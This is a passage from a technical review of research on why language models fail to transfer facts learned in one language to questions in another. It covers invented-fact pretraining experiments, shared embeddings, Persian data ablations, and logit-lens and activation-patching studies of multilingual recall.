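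The researchers mixed the texts, but not the questions, into the pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Half of the data was in English and half in Arabic or Russian. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, which gave 16 combinations with 128 facts each. The facts that appeared 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English simulate those in ECLeKTic.

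For each trained model, Gaber and colleagues fitted an equation to the results for all the facts. Here acc_A is accuracy on questions in language A, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B:

- acc_A = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B
- score = 100 × β_B ÷ β_A

The first coefficient, β_A, is the accuracy gained from one more text in the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from one more text in the other language. A score of 100 means that training on a fact in B helps with questions in A as much as training on it in A does, and a score of zero means that training on it in B doesn't help at all. Because the score is a ratio, a model doesn't score higher just because it learns all facts faster.

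In one English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, the fitted values for English questions were α = 0.489, β_A = 0.000490 and β_B = 0.00000312. The predicted accuracy for a fact that appeared 1,000 times in English and never in Arabic during training is therefore 0.489 + 0.490, or about 98 per cent. If the fact instead appeared 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English, the prediction is 0.489 + 0.003, or about 49 per cent, almost the same as for a fact that never appeared in either language. The score is 100 × 0.00000312 ÷ 0.000490, or 0.64.

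The score, averaged over both directions, was 0.9 per cent for English and Arabic, 1.9 per cent for English and Russian, and 5.9 per cent for an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters. A second set of facts, about imaginary people with common first names and surnames, gave 1.3 per cent for English and Arabic, so rare invented names do not fully explain the low scores. Two remedies from earlier research also made little difference. Swapping some words in the training text for their translations gave at best 2.2 per cent, and training the model to have similar internal states for matching passages gave at best 2.5 per cent.

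When Gaber and colleagues resampled the facts, the 95 per cent interval around the 0.9 ran from −5.5 to 7.4, so the data do not establish that the larger model transfers more. They also trained each model only once, and a second run could give a somewhat different score.

A straight line also fits the data badly. Accuracy climbs quickly over the first few hundred exposures and levels off near 1,000, and a model that never met the facts scores about 34 per cent, well below the line's 49. Gaber and colleagues therefore tried a curve as well:

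- acc_A = a·log(N_A + s·N_B + 1) + b

The value s is the number of exposures in A that one exposure in B is worth. For English and Arabic it was 0.0015, so 1,000 Arabic texts counted for 1.5 English ones. On this curve the model learns most from the first exposures, so 1.5 of them still produce about 13 per cent of the gain from 1,000. The researchers prefer the straight line because the curve's three unknowns can compensate for one another, which makes s unreliable. Both methods place transfer near the bottom of the scale, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

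### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar, word order and subject matter, as well as in their tokens. To test whether tokens alone could block transfer, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. They added 65,536, the size of the vocabulary, to every number in the second copy, so a word numbered 500 in the first copy is numbered 66,036 in the second. The model is not told that the two numbers stand for the same word.

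The score was −2.6 per cent for the small model and −1.5 per cent for the large one, both within the margin of error of zero. The small model scored −0.1 per cent when both copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts. The models had learned English separately in each copy. Their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, were arranged similarly overall in the two copies, and a simple mathematical transformation could bring many matching words together. Without that transformation, a word in one copy was no closer to its match in the other than to an unrelated word.

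The researchers then forced the two copies to share part of each embedding. In the small model, an embedding has 960 numbers. With 20 per cent tying, matching tokens share 192 of these, which training adjusts jointly, and the other 768 can differ. The score rose to 8.6 per cent with 20 per cent tying, 82.7 with 50 per cent and 95.8 with 90 per cent. It also rose, to 59.9 per cent, when the copies completely shared only the most frequent 2 per cent of tokens, which make up half of running text.

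Models can therefore share facts across two vocabularies, but ordinary training does not lead them to do it. Howe and Wingate (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* by measuring how well models predict text. They trained models on up to eight renumbered copies of English, and adding copies slowed learning and worsened the final predictions. With eight copies, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach one particular level of accuracy. The penalty disappeared when all the copies started with identical embeddings. In Gaber and colleagues' test of facts, starting with identical embeddings gave a score of 78.6 per cent, and the embeddings drifted apart during training.

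Howe and Wingate also gave their models passages in one copy, each followed by the same passage in another copy. The models learned to translate between the copies almost perfectly, but with a small number of copies they still did no better than if they had learned each copy separately. A model can evidently translate well between two languages without using that ability to combine what it learns from them.

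Other small models have transferred facts much better. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained models with about 2 million parameters on facts about where and when people were born and died. The facts were written in two artificial languages that shared only the names, cities and years. Accuracy was above 99 per cent in the language where a model had learned a fact, and between 40 and 100 per cent in the other. Shared names give the model a way to link the two languages, which the two copies of English do not provide.

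Blum and colleagues traced the variation to two properties of the training text. One is how much the language reveals about the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often, so a model can improve its early guesses by recognising the language before it has learned any facts. The other is how easily the model can recognise the language, which is trivial when the languages share no words. When the language is both informative and easy to recognise, the model separates the languages early and then learns facts separately in each. Training for ten times as long did not improve transfer between languages, but adding new facts so that each city and year appeared equally often in both languages did, even when no fact appeared in both.

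The even split between languages may have made Gaber and colleagues' results worse. In earlier experiments that treated two copies of English as separate languages, *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) found weak sharing when the copies were equally common in training and better sharing when one dominated. English dominates the training text of many real models. The benefit of imbalance was less clear in the same study's tests with English and French.

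### Writing Arabic with English tokens

If separate tokens are the obstacle, giving Arabic the same tokens as English should help. Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English equivalents from a very large dictionary and kept the Arabic word order and grammar. Where several Arabic words had the same translation, they added a number, as in "dog1", so that software could turn the text back into Arabic. They transliterated words missing from the dictionary into Latin letters.

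The researchers used two controls to test whether the meanings of the shared tokens matter. In the first, they shuffled the dictionary to replace Arabic words with English words of unrelated meaning. In the second, they spelled every Arabic word in Latin letters without translating it. The table gives percentage scores for models with 360 million parameters.

| Form of the second language | English–Arabic | English–Russian |
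|---|---|---|
| Own script | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Word-by-word translation into English tokens | 12.6 | 23.3 |
| Same, with a shuffled dictionary | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Spelled in Latin letters | −0.3 | – |

The improvement over Arabic script is larger than the noise, with a difference of 11.7 points (interval 7.5 to 16.1) when both models are tested on the same resampled facts. The controls show that the two languages need to share tokens that mean the same thing in both, and that sharing letters or tokens alone is not enough. Most of the gain was in transfer from Arabic to English. For English questions, reading a fact in translated Arabic helped 17.9 per cent as much as reading it in English, but the figure in the other direction was only 7.3 per cent.

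Gaber and colleagues conclude that separate tokens are the main obstacle to transfer, and that other differences between languages only weaken it. The experiments with copied English show that separate tokens are enough to prevent transfer, but not that they are the main obstacle between real languages, where removing the separation still left the score at 12.6 or 23.3 out of a possible 100. Tying half of each embedding gave 82.7 per cent for the copies of English but 1.7 for translated Arabic. Sharing one particular set of tokens gave 51.7 per cent between the copies and 1.6 between English and Arabic. A crude dictionary may explain some of the shortfall, and word order and words without exact equivalents probably explain some of it too.

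The large model's results also cast some doubt on the remedy. The model already scored 5.9 per cent with Arabic script, and translation into English tokens raised its score to 12.5 per cent, no better than the small model's. The interval for this 6.6-point improvement runs from 1.8 to 11.4 points.

### Real facts with the Persian text removed

Invented facts may be unusually hard to transfer, because a model has no other information about their subjects. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used real facts and removed them from the target-language text. They began with a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens, nearly all English. They then trained it on up to 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, with some English mixed in so that it would not forget what it had learned.

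Their dataset, SIFT, has 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death (Princeton). Of these, 386 have subjects known around the world and 114 have subjects from the Persian-speaking world. For each fact, the researchers put five possible answers into the same sentence, one at a time, and recorded which version the model gave the highest probability.

If the question is where an Iranian poet was born and only one of the five cities is in Iran, a model can answer correctly by noticing that the name is Persian. In the harder version, all five cities are in Iran. For a question about a capital, the wrong answers might include the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. Oji and colleagues call these wrong answers hard distractors, and all the results below use them.

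The researchers trained separate models on different versions of the Persian text. The table gives accuracy on Persian questions, in per cent.

| Persian text in training | All facts | Facts answered correctly in English | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full text | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
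| Sentences naming the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

Blind guessing among five answers would give 20 per cent. The English-only model got 26 per cent, which Oji and colleagues treat as the floor. A model can learn the connection between Einstein and Princeton from neighbouring sentences, so removing only the sentences that name both was not enough. Removing every sentence that mentions Einstein prevents this. The last row shows that removing text did no harm in itself.

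After all mentions of the subject were removed, the model answered 39.9 per cent of Persian questions correctly when it had the English answer right, and 24.4 per cent when it had the English answer wrong. Easy questions could produce such a gap without any transfer, but the gap is only about 3 points in the English-only model, so some facts did transfer from English to Persian.

The share of facts the model retrieves, r, can be roughly estimated by correcting for guessing. If the model gets 26 per cent of the remaining facts right by chance, then r + 0.26 × (1 − r) = 0.399, and r is about 0.19. Some of the correct English answers were also guesses, so the share among facts the model had actually learned in English may be nearer a quarter or a third. Transfer is limited, but greater than the score of about 1 per cent for invented facts suggests.

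One likely reason is how often the subjects appeared in the model's English training text. Transfer was close to the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46 to 51 per cent for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. The typical general subject had about 196,000 mentions, and the typical Persian-related subject had 284. Gaber and colleagues' curve would predict a similar pattern. If an English mention counted for a thousandth as much as a Persian one, 196,000 English mentions would equal about 200 Persian mentions, and 284 would equal less than one. This comparison is only illustrative, because the curve comes from another pair of languages and a text can mention Einstein without including where he died.

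Oji and colleagues also report that general facts transferred at 41.5 per cent and Persian-related facts at 25.0 per cent. The second figure is very weak evidence, since it represents only six of 24 facts. The model answered just 21.1 per cent of the Persian-related questions correctly in English, about what guessing would give, so it had little to transfer. A shortage of English text about Iranian subjects could explain the lower transfer rate without any special difficulty in moving facts between languages.

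Replacing the missing sentences with neutral ones made Persian accuracy worse, even though the model then saw the names in Persian script. The researchers suggest that repeating a name without useful context leads the model to form a shallow, Persian-only representation of the person. The repetition itself may also have lowered accuracy. In either case, seeing a name in a new script is not enough for the model to connect it with what it learned under the old spelling.

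### Evidence of partial sharing

Accuracy alone cannot show whether two languages use the same part of a model. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) tested this by switching off neurons, the units inside each layer that respond to particular patterns. Their models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens, half in English and half in German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They asked the models questions from *PolyFact* (2026), a dataset of 58,807 facts in 12 languages.

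For each fact that a model answered correctly in both languages, they found the 100 neurons that contributed most to the answer in each language. They set one group of neurons to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. Because switching off neurons important for a different fact also does a lot of damage, they subtracted that effect:

- sharing = (d_cross − b_cross) ÷ (d_own − b_own)

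Here d_cross is the fall in, for example, the French answer after switching off the neurons found with the English question, and d_own is the fall after switching off those found with the French question. The two b terms are the corresponding falls after switching off neurons for other facts. If the French answer falls by 6 units without the English-question neurons, by 8 without the French-question neurons, and by 4 in both cases without neurons for other facts, sharing is (6 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4), or 0.5.

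The amount of sharing depended on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer covered 419 languages and had few tokens for each, so it cut words into small fragments. With it, sharing was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. A tokenizer made only for the model's two languages raised these figures to 0.56 and 0.33. German rose from 0.51 to 0.61, though partly because switching off German's own neurons did less damage, and Chinese hardly changed. Arabic still showed some sharing with English, although the two languages have almost no tokens in common under either tokenizer.

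These figures may overstate how far the models share facts across languages. If the answer to a question is Germany, some neurons may make the model more likely to name Germany in any language, whatever the question. These neurons would count as shared even if the model had learned the fact separately in each language. Comparing them with the neurons for another fact whose answer is also Germany would help rule this out. The test also leaves out every fact that a model can answer in only one language, and those facts matter most for the cross-lingual gap.

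The study's title could also mislead, because "transfer" there means how much a second language improves a model's general ability to predict text. The tokenizer made almost no difference to that improvement. The study did not test whether a fact learned only in English becomes available in Arabic.

An earlier study, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used 1,197 facts in 12 languages to test versions saved during the training of OLMo 7B, an open model with searchable training text. In the last version, trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, the number of documents that mentioned both parts of a fact correlated strongly (0.93) with whether the model could recall it. English accuracy reached about 80 per cent after roughly an eighth of that training and then barely improved.

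Liu and colleagues also looked for facts that the model recalled although they were rare in the language of the question. They found 209 in Arabic, 190 in Greek and 384 in Catalan, compared with 7 in English. They attribute most of these to transfer from English. This transfer appeared early in training and mainly involved names. But their definition of rare varied by language. In Arabic it meant fewer than 3,485 documents, so a fact could count as rare and still appear often enough for the model to learn it directly. Many of the facts also concerned continents or religions, which have so few possible answers that a model can often guess correctly. The study supports some transfer but cannot measure how much, because the researchers did not control the training data.

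*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer in a much stronger model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The test used passages from 20 English books, newly translated into six languages, including Yoruba, Tahitian and Maithili, so no model could have memorised the translations. GPT-4o named the book and its author for 69.4 per cent of the translated passages. When asked for a character's name that had been hidden, it answered correctly 6.3 per cent of the time.

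The first figure shows that text in a language with little presence on the web can lead a model to something it learned mainly in other languages. The model doesn't need to remember the English sentences to do this, because characters' names and the plot often identify a famous book, and summaries of it exist in many languages. Shuffling the words of published translations lowered accuracy by only 7 per cent in a workshop version of *OWL*, so the model can rely heavily on individual words. The model mostly failed to find hidden names, which requires a more exact memory of the passage. A whole passage, like the opening of an article, also gives far more help than a short question, so success does not mean that the model could answer a bare question in Tahitian.

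### How far small models can stand in for large ones

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so an exact comparison is impossible. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that scores well below the best on ECLeKTic, has roughly 120 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as Gaber and colleagues' large model, 200 times as many as Oji and colleagues' and over 300 times as many as the small models used for most of the results on separate tokens. OLMo had been trained on about 12 times as many tokens as Gaber and colleagues' large model and more than 200 times as many as their small one.

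The evidence on whether model size helps is mixed. The score for English and Arabic rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per cent between the two sizes, but this difference is within the noise, and the score for the copies of English stayed at zero. Howe and Wingate trained English–Chinese models with 87 to 620 million parameters and found them nearly as inefficient as models with separate tokens for each language. They make no claim about larger models, partly because their bigger ones had too little training.

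Finished models do far better than these results would suggest. Gemini 3 Flash's high HAT score is compatible with the 5.9 per cent score here because HAT compares a finished model's success rates, while Gaber and colleagues' score measures how much a single exposure in another language contributes compared with a native one. A fact mentioned thousands of times in its source language could still become available in other languages, even if each mention contributed little there. Leading models have also been trained on many pages that give a name in two scripts, whereas none of Gaber and colleagues' training texts connected the Arabic spelling of an invented name with the English one.

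Small models can therefore show how a separation between languages arises, but not how much of the remaining gap in the Gemini and Claude models it causes. Some separation probably remains in those models, because their gap still varies with script.

### Stored twice, or stored on one side

Gaber and colleagues write that a model that learns a fact separately in each language has used capacity to store it twice, and that later fixes cannot recover that capacity. Their measurements do not establish this. Their score shows that training a model on a fact in Arabic barely improves its answers to English questions, but it does not show how the model stores a fact it was trained on in both languages. The score would be low if the model stored two copies, but also if it stored one copy that it had to learn to retrieve separately in each language.

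Facts that appear only in Arabic are a simpler case. The model answers Arabic questions about the spice Arqous, so the fact is stored in its weights and can be retrieved in Arabic. The English question might fail for any of three reasons, which all give the same score: the model does not connect the name Arqous with its Arabic spelling, it connects the names but cannot get from there to celery, or it reaches the Arabic word for celery but does not match it with the English option.

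The name is an obvious possible cause of the low score. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters did not help, which suggests that a different script is not the only problem. But the method gives each Arabic letter a fixed Latin equivalent, and Arabic usually omits short vowels, so a converted name can still look quite unlike its English spelling. The people with common names are a better control, since a model could have learned both spellings of those names from ordinary text. The models scored almost as low on questions about them. That set was noisier, however, because the models could answer many of its questions without having seen the facts.

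A more direct test would add training texts stating only that the two spellings refer to the same thing. If English accuracy then rose for all the facts that appeared only in Arabic in the training data, the missing link between the names would have been the obstacle. If accuracy stayed low, the obstacle would be at a later step in retrieval. The test could use the same models and questions, with a little extra training.

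Work on larger models suggests that they can retrieve some facts stored on the source-language side. Diskind and colleagues recovered facts that ordinary questions had missed by changing the languages in the prompt, without changing any weights. *PolyFact* reports that the gains from rewarding models for correct answers across 12 languages carried over to languages outside that training, at least for models that were already multilingual. Neither result shows that the models stored the facts in a form shared across languages, since they could have retrieved them through the source language.

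## How a multilingual model recalls a fact, layer by layer

A model may reach a fact directly or through another language, depending on what happens in the layers between the question and the answer. Researchers have mostly studied those layers using facts far better known than the founding year of Kreeda Bharti. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with the prompt "The official religion in Thailand is". (Thailand has no official religion, but the expected answer is Buddhism, its main one.) The paper's Japanese template, filled in for Thailand, is タイで主に信仰されている宗教は, roughly "the religion people mainly follow in Thailand is", and the correct continuation is 仏教 (Buddhism).

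Both prompts contain a subject, Thailand, and a relation, the main religion. The model predicts the next word from its state at the last position, which is "is" in English and the particle は in Japanese. Neither word has anything to do with Thailand or religion, so the layers have to move that information from earlier positions to the last one.

### Recall in English

The usual account of how language models recall facts comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied two older English models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. Every layer in these models has an attention block, which copies information between positions, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately.

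According to this account, the early layers gather information about the subject at the last token of its name. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the state at that position into a ranking of words and counted how many of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Nearly half did in the later layers. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention blocks reduced it by less than 30. The state at "Thailand" would similarly include Buddhism and much else about the country.

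Attention then brings the relation to the last position, followed by information about the subject. Geva and colleagues established this order by preventing the last position from attending to particular words over several consecutive layers, then measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability most in the earlier layers, by 35 to 45 per cent, while blocking the subject lowered it most in later layers, by up to 60 per cent. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence, which matters for Japanese, where the subject, Thailand, comes before the relation, religion.

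Once the relation is at the last position, attention uses it to pick one fact from the subject's state. In 68 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top-ranked word in at least one of the updates that attention blocks added to the last position. That word had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP blocks are important for recall in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more in Qwen models.

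### Reading a layer with the logit lens

Geva and colleagues obtained their word rankings with the logit lens. To get next-token probabilities from its final state, a model multiplies the state by a matrix, U, which gives every token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the state h at an earlier layer:

- probabilities at layer l = softmax(U × h_l)

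This needs no extra training, because the state is a list of the same length at every layer.

Lu and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, testing ten relations in six languages. At layer 16, the English word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at the last position for 43 per cent of English prompts and 33 per cent of prompts in the other languages. For Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly, the English answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 10 and reached the top at layer 21 on average. The Japanese answer ranked above it only in the last few layers. For the prompt about Thailand, the lens would typically show "religion", then "Buddhism", and 仏教 only at the end. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the answer in English and then converts it into Japanese.

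The lens alone cannot establish that. Suppose a state scores 10 for "Buddhism" and 7 for 仏教. Probabilities grow exponentially with the scores, so the English word gets about 20 times the probability of the Japanese one, even though the state points strongly towards both. The lens would show "Buddhism" whether the state represents an English word or an idea that lies a little closer to the English word. The lens also misses any information that does not yet favour a particular word, and it is least reliable in the early layers. Even an accurate reading does not show whether later layers use that information.

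### Swapping states with activation patching

Activation patching tests how a model's internal state at a chosen position and layer affects its output. The researcher saves that state while the model processes one prompt, then replaces the corresponding state with it while the model processes a second prompt. If the output changes, the copied state caused the change.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B translate "lemon" from French into Chinese, but replaced its state at the last position with one from a run that was translating "book" from German into Italian. With states from layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese for lemon. States from about layers 12 to 16 produced "limone", the Italian for lemon, and those from later layers produced "libro", the Italian for book. This suggests that in this task the output language reaches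 the last position before the concept does.

Patching gives stronger evidence than the lens, but it shows only what information is available at a position. The model may have computed that information elsewhere. If a patch has no effect, the information may be at other positions. A successful patch may also transfer something more general than the researcher intended, such as a signal to write in English.

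### Ten more languages

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) extends the English account to ten other languages. Two of the models it studies, XGLM and EuroLLM, are decoder-only. Like the models above, they use a single stack of layers to process the prompt and generate the answer. The third, mT5, uses a separate stack for each. Like Geva and colleagues, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues used only facts that the model completed correctly.

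Much of the account of factual recall in English also held for the multilingual models. Information about the subject reached the last position in the later layers, and early MLP blocks at the subject tokens mattered in EuroLLM and mT5, though not in XGLM. Unlike in the English account, MLP blocks in the decoder-only models helped attention extract the answer.

Fierro and colleagues copied the state at the last position from an English prompt into another prompt, one layer at a time, to find out at which layer the relation, the language and the answer each reach that position. The table gives one example of each test and the output that shows what the copied state contained.

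| State copied from | State copied into | Revealing output | What the state contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but not yet the answer |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es ("The official language of France is") | París, in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the language |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es ("The capital of Germany is") | Berlin, in English | The relation and the language, but not yet the answer |

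In XGLM and EuroLLM, states from the middle layers often produced answers like París, which combine the relation from the English prompt with the language of the Spanish prompt. States from somewhat later layers also carried over the language, producing answers like the English Berlin, and states from even later layers produced the English prompt's own answer. The relation therefore appears in the states before the language, and the language before the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language appeared at about the same time.

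A relation taken from an English prompt works on a subject written in Spanish, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model represents subjects and relations in largely the same way in every language. They also conclude that extraction is language-specific, because the output language is in place before the answer. The experiment supports this second conclusion less well, because an instruction to answer in Japanese could reach the last position early and stay there while the model retrieves an English-like "Buddhism", which later layers then convert. This would fit both the patching results and Lu and colleagues' lens results.

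Fierro and colleagues could not check the order for Japanese in the decoder-only models because XGLM completed only 6 Japanese facts correctly and EuroLLM 42, compared with 1,812 and 2,332 in English. The order they found in other languages is the reverse of the one in Dumas and colleagues' translation task. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the last position first takes in whatever defines the task: the relation in a factual prompt, or the output language in a translation prompt.

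### Where the output language is set

More recent patching experiments suggest that the choice of language happens in stages. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one language direction and badly in another. They copied the state at the last position from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they also copied states from good runs on unrelated sentences. If both have the same effect, that effect cannot depend on the content of the sentence.

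When the good translation was into English, states copied from before layer 15 (of 34) did almost nothing. By layer 16, copied states switched the output to English, even if they came from unrelated sentences. At layer 17, states from the matching sentence began to help more than unrelated ones. In tests where both translations were into the same language, so that only the content could improve, this difference grew from 0.4 points to 4.4 on a common measure of translation quality. In a reading test with four options, copying the matching state raised accuracy from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17, while unrelated states left it near chance. When the good translation was into a language other than English, copied states mostly did not change the output language until about layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed these steps in the same order but at different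 layers, and the steps were less distinct in Llama.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default setting for English, which later layers replace with the language specified in the prompt. However, the copied states came from prompts that specified English, so the signal could be that instruction, taking effect earlier for English than for other languages. Either way, the model can hold a signal for English separately from the content of its answer. When the lens shows "Buddhism" in the middle of a Japanese prompt, it may be detecting a language-neutral idea together with such a signal.

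### English or a shared space

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens showed "flower" in the middle layers and 花 only at the end. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens showed no suitable word in the first 40. English dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated in the last ten.

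Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They rejected the simpler reading that it translates into English and back. They measured how closely each state aligned with the directions that determine the next word. The alignment was only about 20 per cent on their scale until layer 70, then rose to about 30 per cent as Chinese became dominant, so the lens missed much of what the middle layers contained.

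Lu and colleagues take a more English-centred view, based on causal evidence as well as the lens. They identified the attention heads, units within an attention block, that contributed most to English recall of each relation. Switching off the top five also damaged correct answers in the other languages, so the languages share these heads, but a head found with English prompts need not work in English. The lens results also leave room for other routes. The model correctly answered 508 prompts in other languages, and the English answer ranked first at layer 21 in 385 of them, or 76 per cent. In the rest, the model either took a different route or passed through states that the lens could not read as English. Only about 13 per cent of the subject tokens appeared in English in the middle layers, so there is little sign that the model translates the whole question.

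A model trained without English offers a more direct test. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on different mixtures of five languages, with English at 20 to 90 per cent of the text, and one model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the reproduced output at that layer and all later ones, so researchers can trace how one feature influences another.

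To measure how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues counted the passages in each language that activated it:

- p_l = passages in language l that activate the feature ÷ all passages that activate it
- score = −Σ p_l × log p_l, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, regardless of the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, so models do not need English as a working language to share features across languages in the middle layers. English still had some influence, because the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77 to 84 per cent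 as the share of English increased.

These models had only about 178 million parameters, and the prompts tested common words, as in "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". A larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed the same rise and fall, but this doesn't show that models share obscure facts across languages. Gaber and colleagues' small models transferred almost no invented facts between English and Arabic. A model can evidently use the same features for "winter" in every language and still fail to connect a rare name with a fact it learned in another language.

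Patching experiments also support a shared space. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several pairs of languages and patched the average into a translation prompt for a different pair. The model translated the concept better with the patch than without it, whereas the average should have been a useless mixture if each language had its own version of the concept. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the test at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM 1.7B and found that the shared space appeared early. When they examined the outputs, they found that some of the apparent improvement came from a change of meaning. With the patch, for example, the model translated the Spanish "mañana" as "tomorrow" instead of "morning", probably because averaging over languages removes a second meaning that a word has in only one of them.

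Körner and colleagues also compared this mixed average, which contained no English, with states from a prompt that copied English words. If the middle layers worked in English, the English states should have been more effective. For output in Russian or Chinese, they were no better than the mixed average and sometimes worse. The comparison is not quite even, because the average drew on at least 30 language pairs and the English states on only one, and averaging can remove noise. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that other languages reach the middle layers only through English.

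A space shared by several languages is not necessarily neutral between them. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English and one of eight other languages with models trained on English alone. Adding the second language changed the positions of English concepts relative to one another by more than they varied between repeated English-only runs. A lens can also pick up languages other than English. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), 38.5 per cent of the top words in an audio model's middle layers were Chinese, although the recordings and prompts were in English.

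The evidence as a whole favours a shared space that usually lies closer to English, at least in models trained mostly on English text. The two views are more similar than the debate suggests, because for many questions a strong enough bias towards English would have much the same effect as translation. They still differ on which languages should be difficult.

### What each view predicts about cost

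If the model works in English internally, it must convert a Japanese question into an English-like form at the start and convert the answer into Japanese at the end, while an English question needs neither step. Every other language should then be at a disadvantage, even one with plenty of training text. The model should also recall a fact it learned from Hindi text most easily when asked in English, provided that it recognises the name.

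If the model works in a shared space, it has to convert every language, including English, into that space and back into words. The difficulty depends on how well the model has learned those two steps for each language. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models split Arabic words into small fragments and used layers up to the third to reassemble them, which left fewer layers for everything else. They also found that the features that turn a shared idea into words were weaker for languages in which the models did poorly. On this view, better tokens and more training text could make Arabic as easy to convert as English, and a Hindi question might be the easiest way to reach a fact learned from Hindi text.

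On either view, extra difficulty in recalling a fact would lead to more errors, more thinking or more repeated attempts, but would not make a single pass longer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 19 per cent more thinking tokens in target languages than in source languages, which fits both views because the comparison does not separate out English.

A better test would ask in Hindi, English and Hebrew about facts documented only in Hindi, and record both accuracy and thinking tokens. If English needed the fewest tokens, that would support the English-centred view. If Hindi did, that would count against the English-centred view but would not establish a shared space, because compartmentalized storage would produce the same result. The test would also need to check that the model recognises each name, which is easy for Thailand but much less certain for Kreeda Bharti in Hebrew letters.

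## When the model fails to recognise a name in another script

When asked in Hebrew what year Kreeda Bharti was founded, a model can fail to recognise the name before it retrieves any fact. The model learned the year alongside the name in Devanagari, क्रीड़ा भारती, but the question spells it in Hebrew letters. If the model does not connect the Hebrew spelling to the organisation, it cannot use that spelling to retrieve the year, however well it stored the year.

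Respelling a name loses information at each step. The middle consonant of the first Hindi word lies between an r and a d, and Latin spellings include Krida and Kreeda. The second word appears as Bharti or Bharati. Hebrew has no letter for the breathy "bh" and usually omits short vowels, so a translator might write קרידה בהרטי, or add a letter for the long a. Someone reading the Hebrew could take the first word as Krida, Kreeda or Karida. The second begins with a letter that is also the Hebrew prefix for "in", so it could be Bharti, Beharti or "in Harti". A person who knows the organisation recognises the right name at once, because only one candidate is a real Indian sports body. The model has to do the same, and if it answers without reasoning first, it has to do so in its early layers.

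### Whether a change of script is an obstacle in itself

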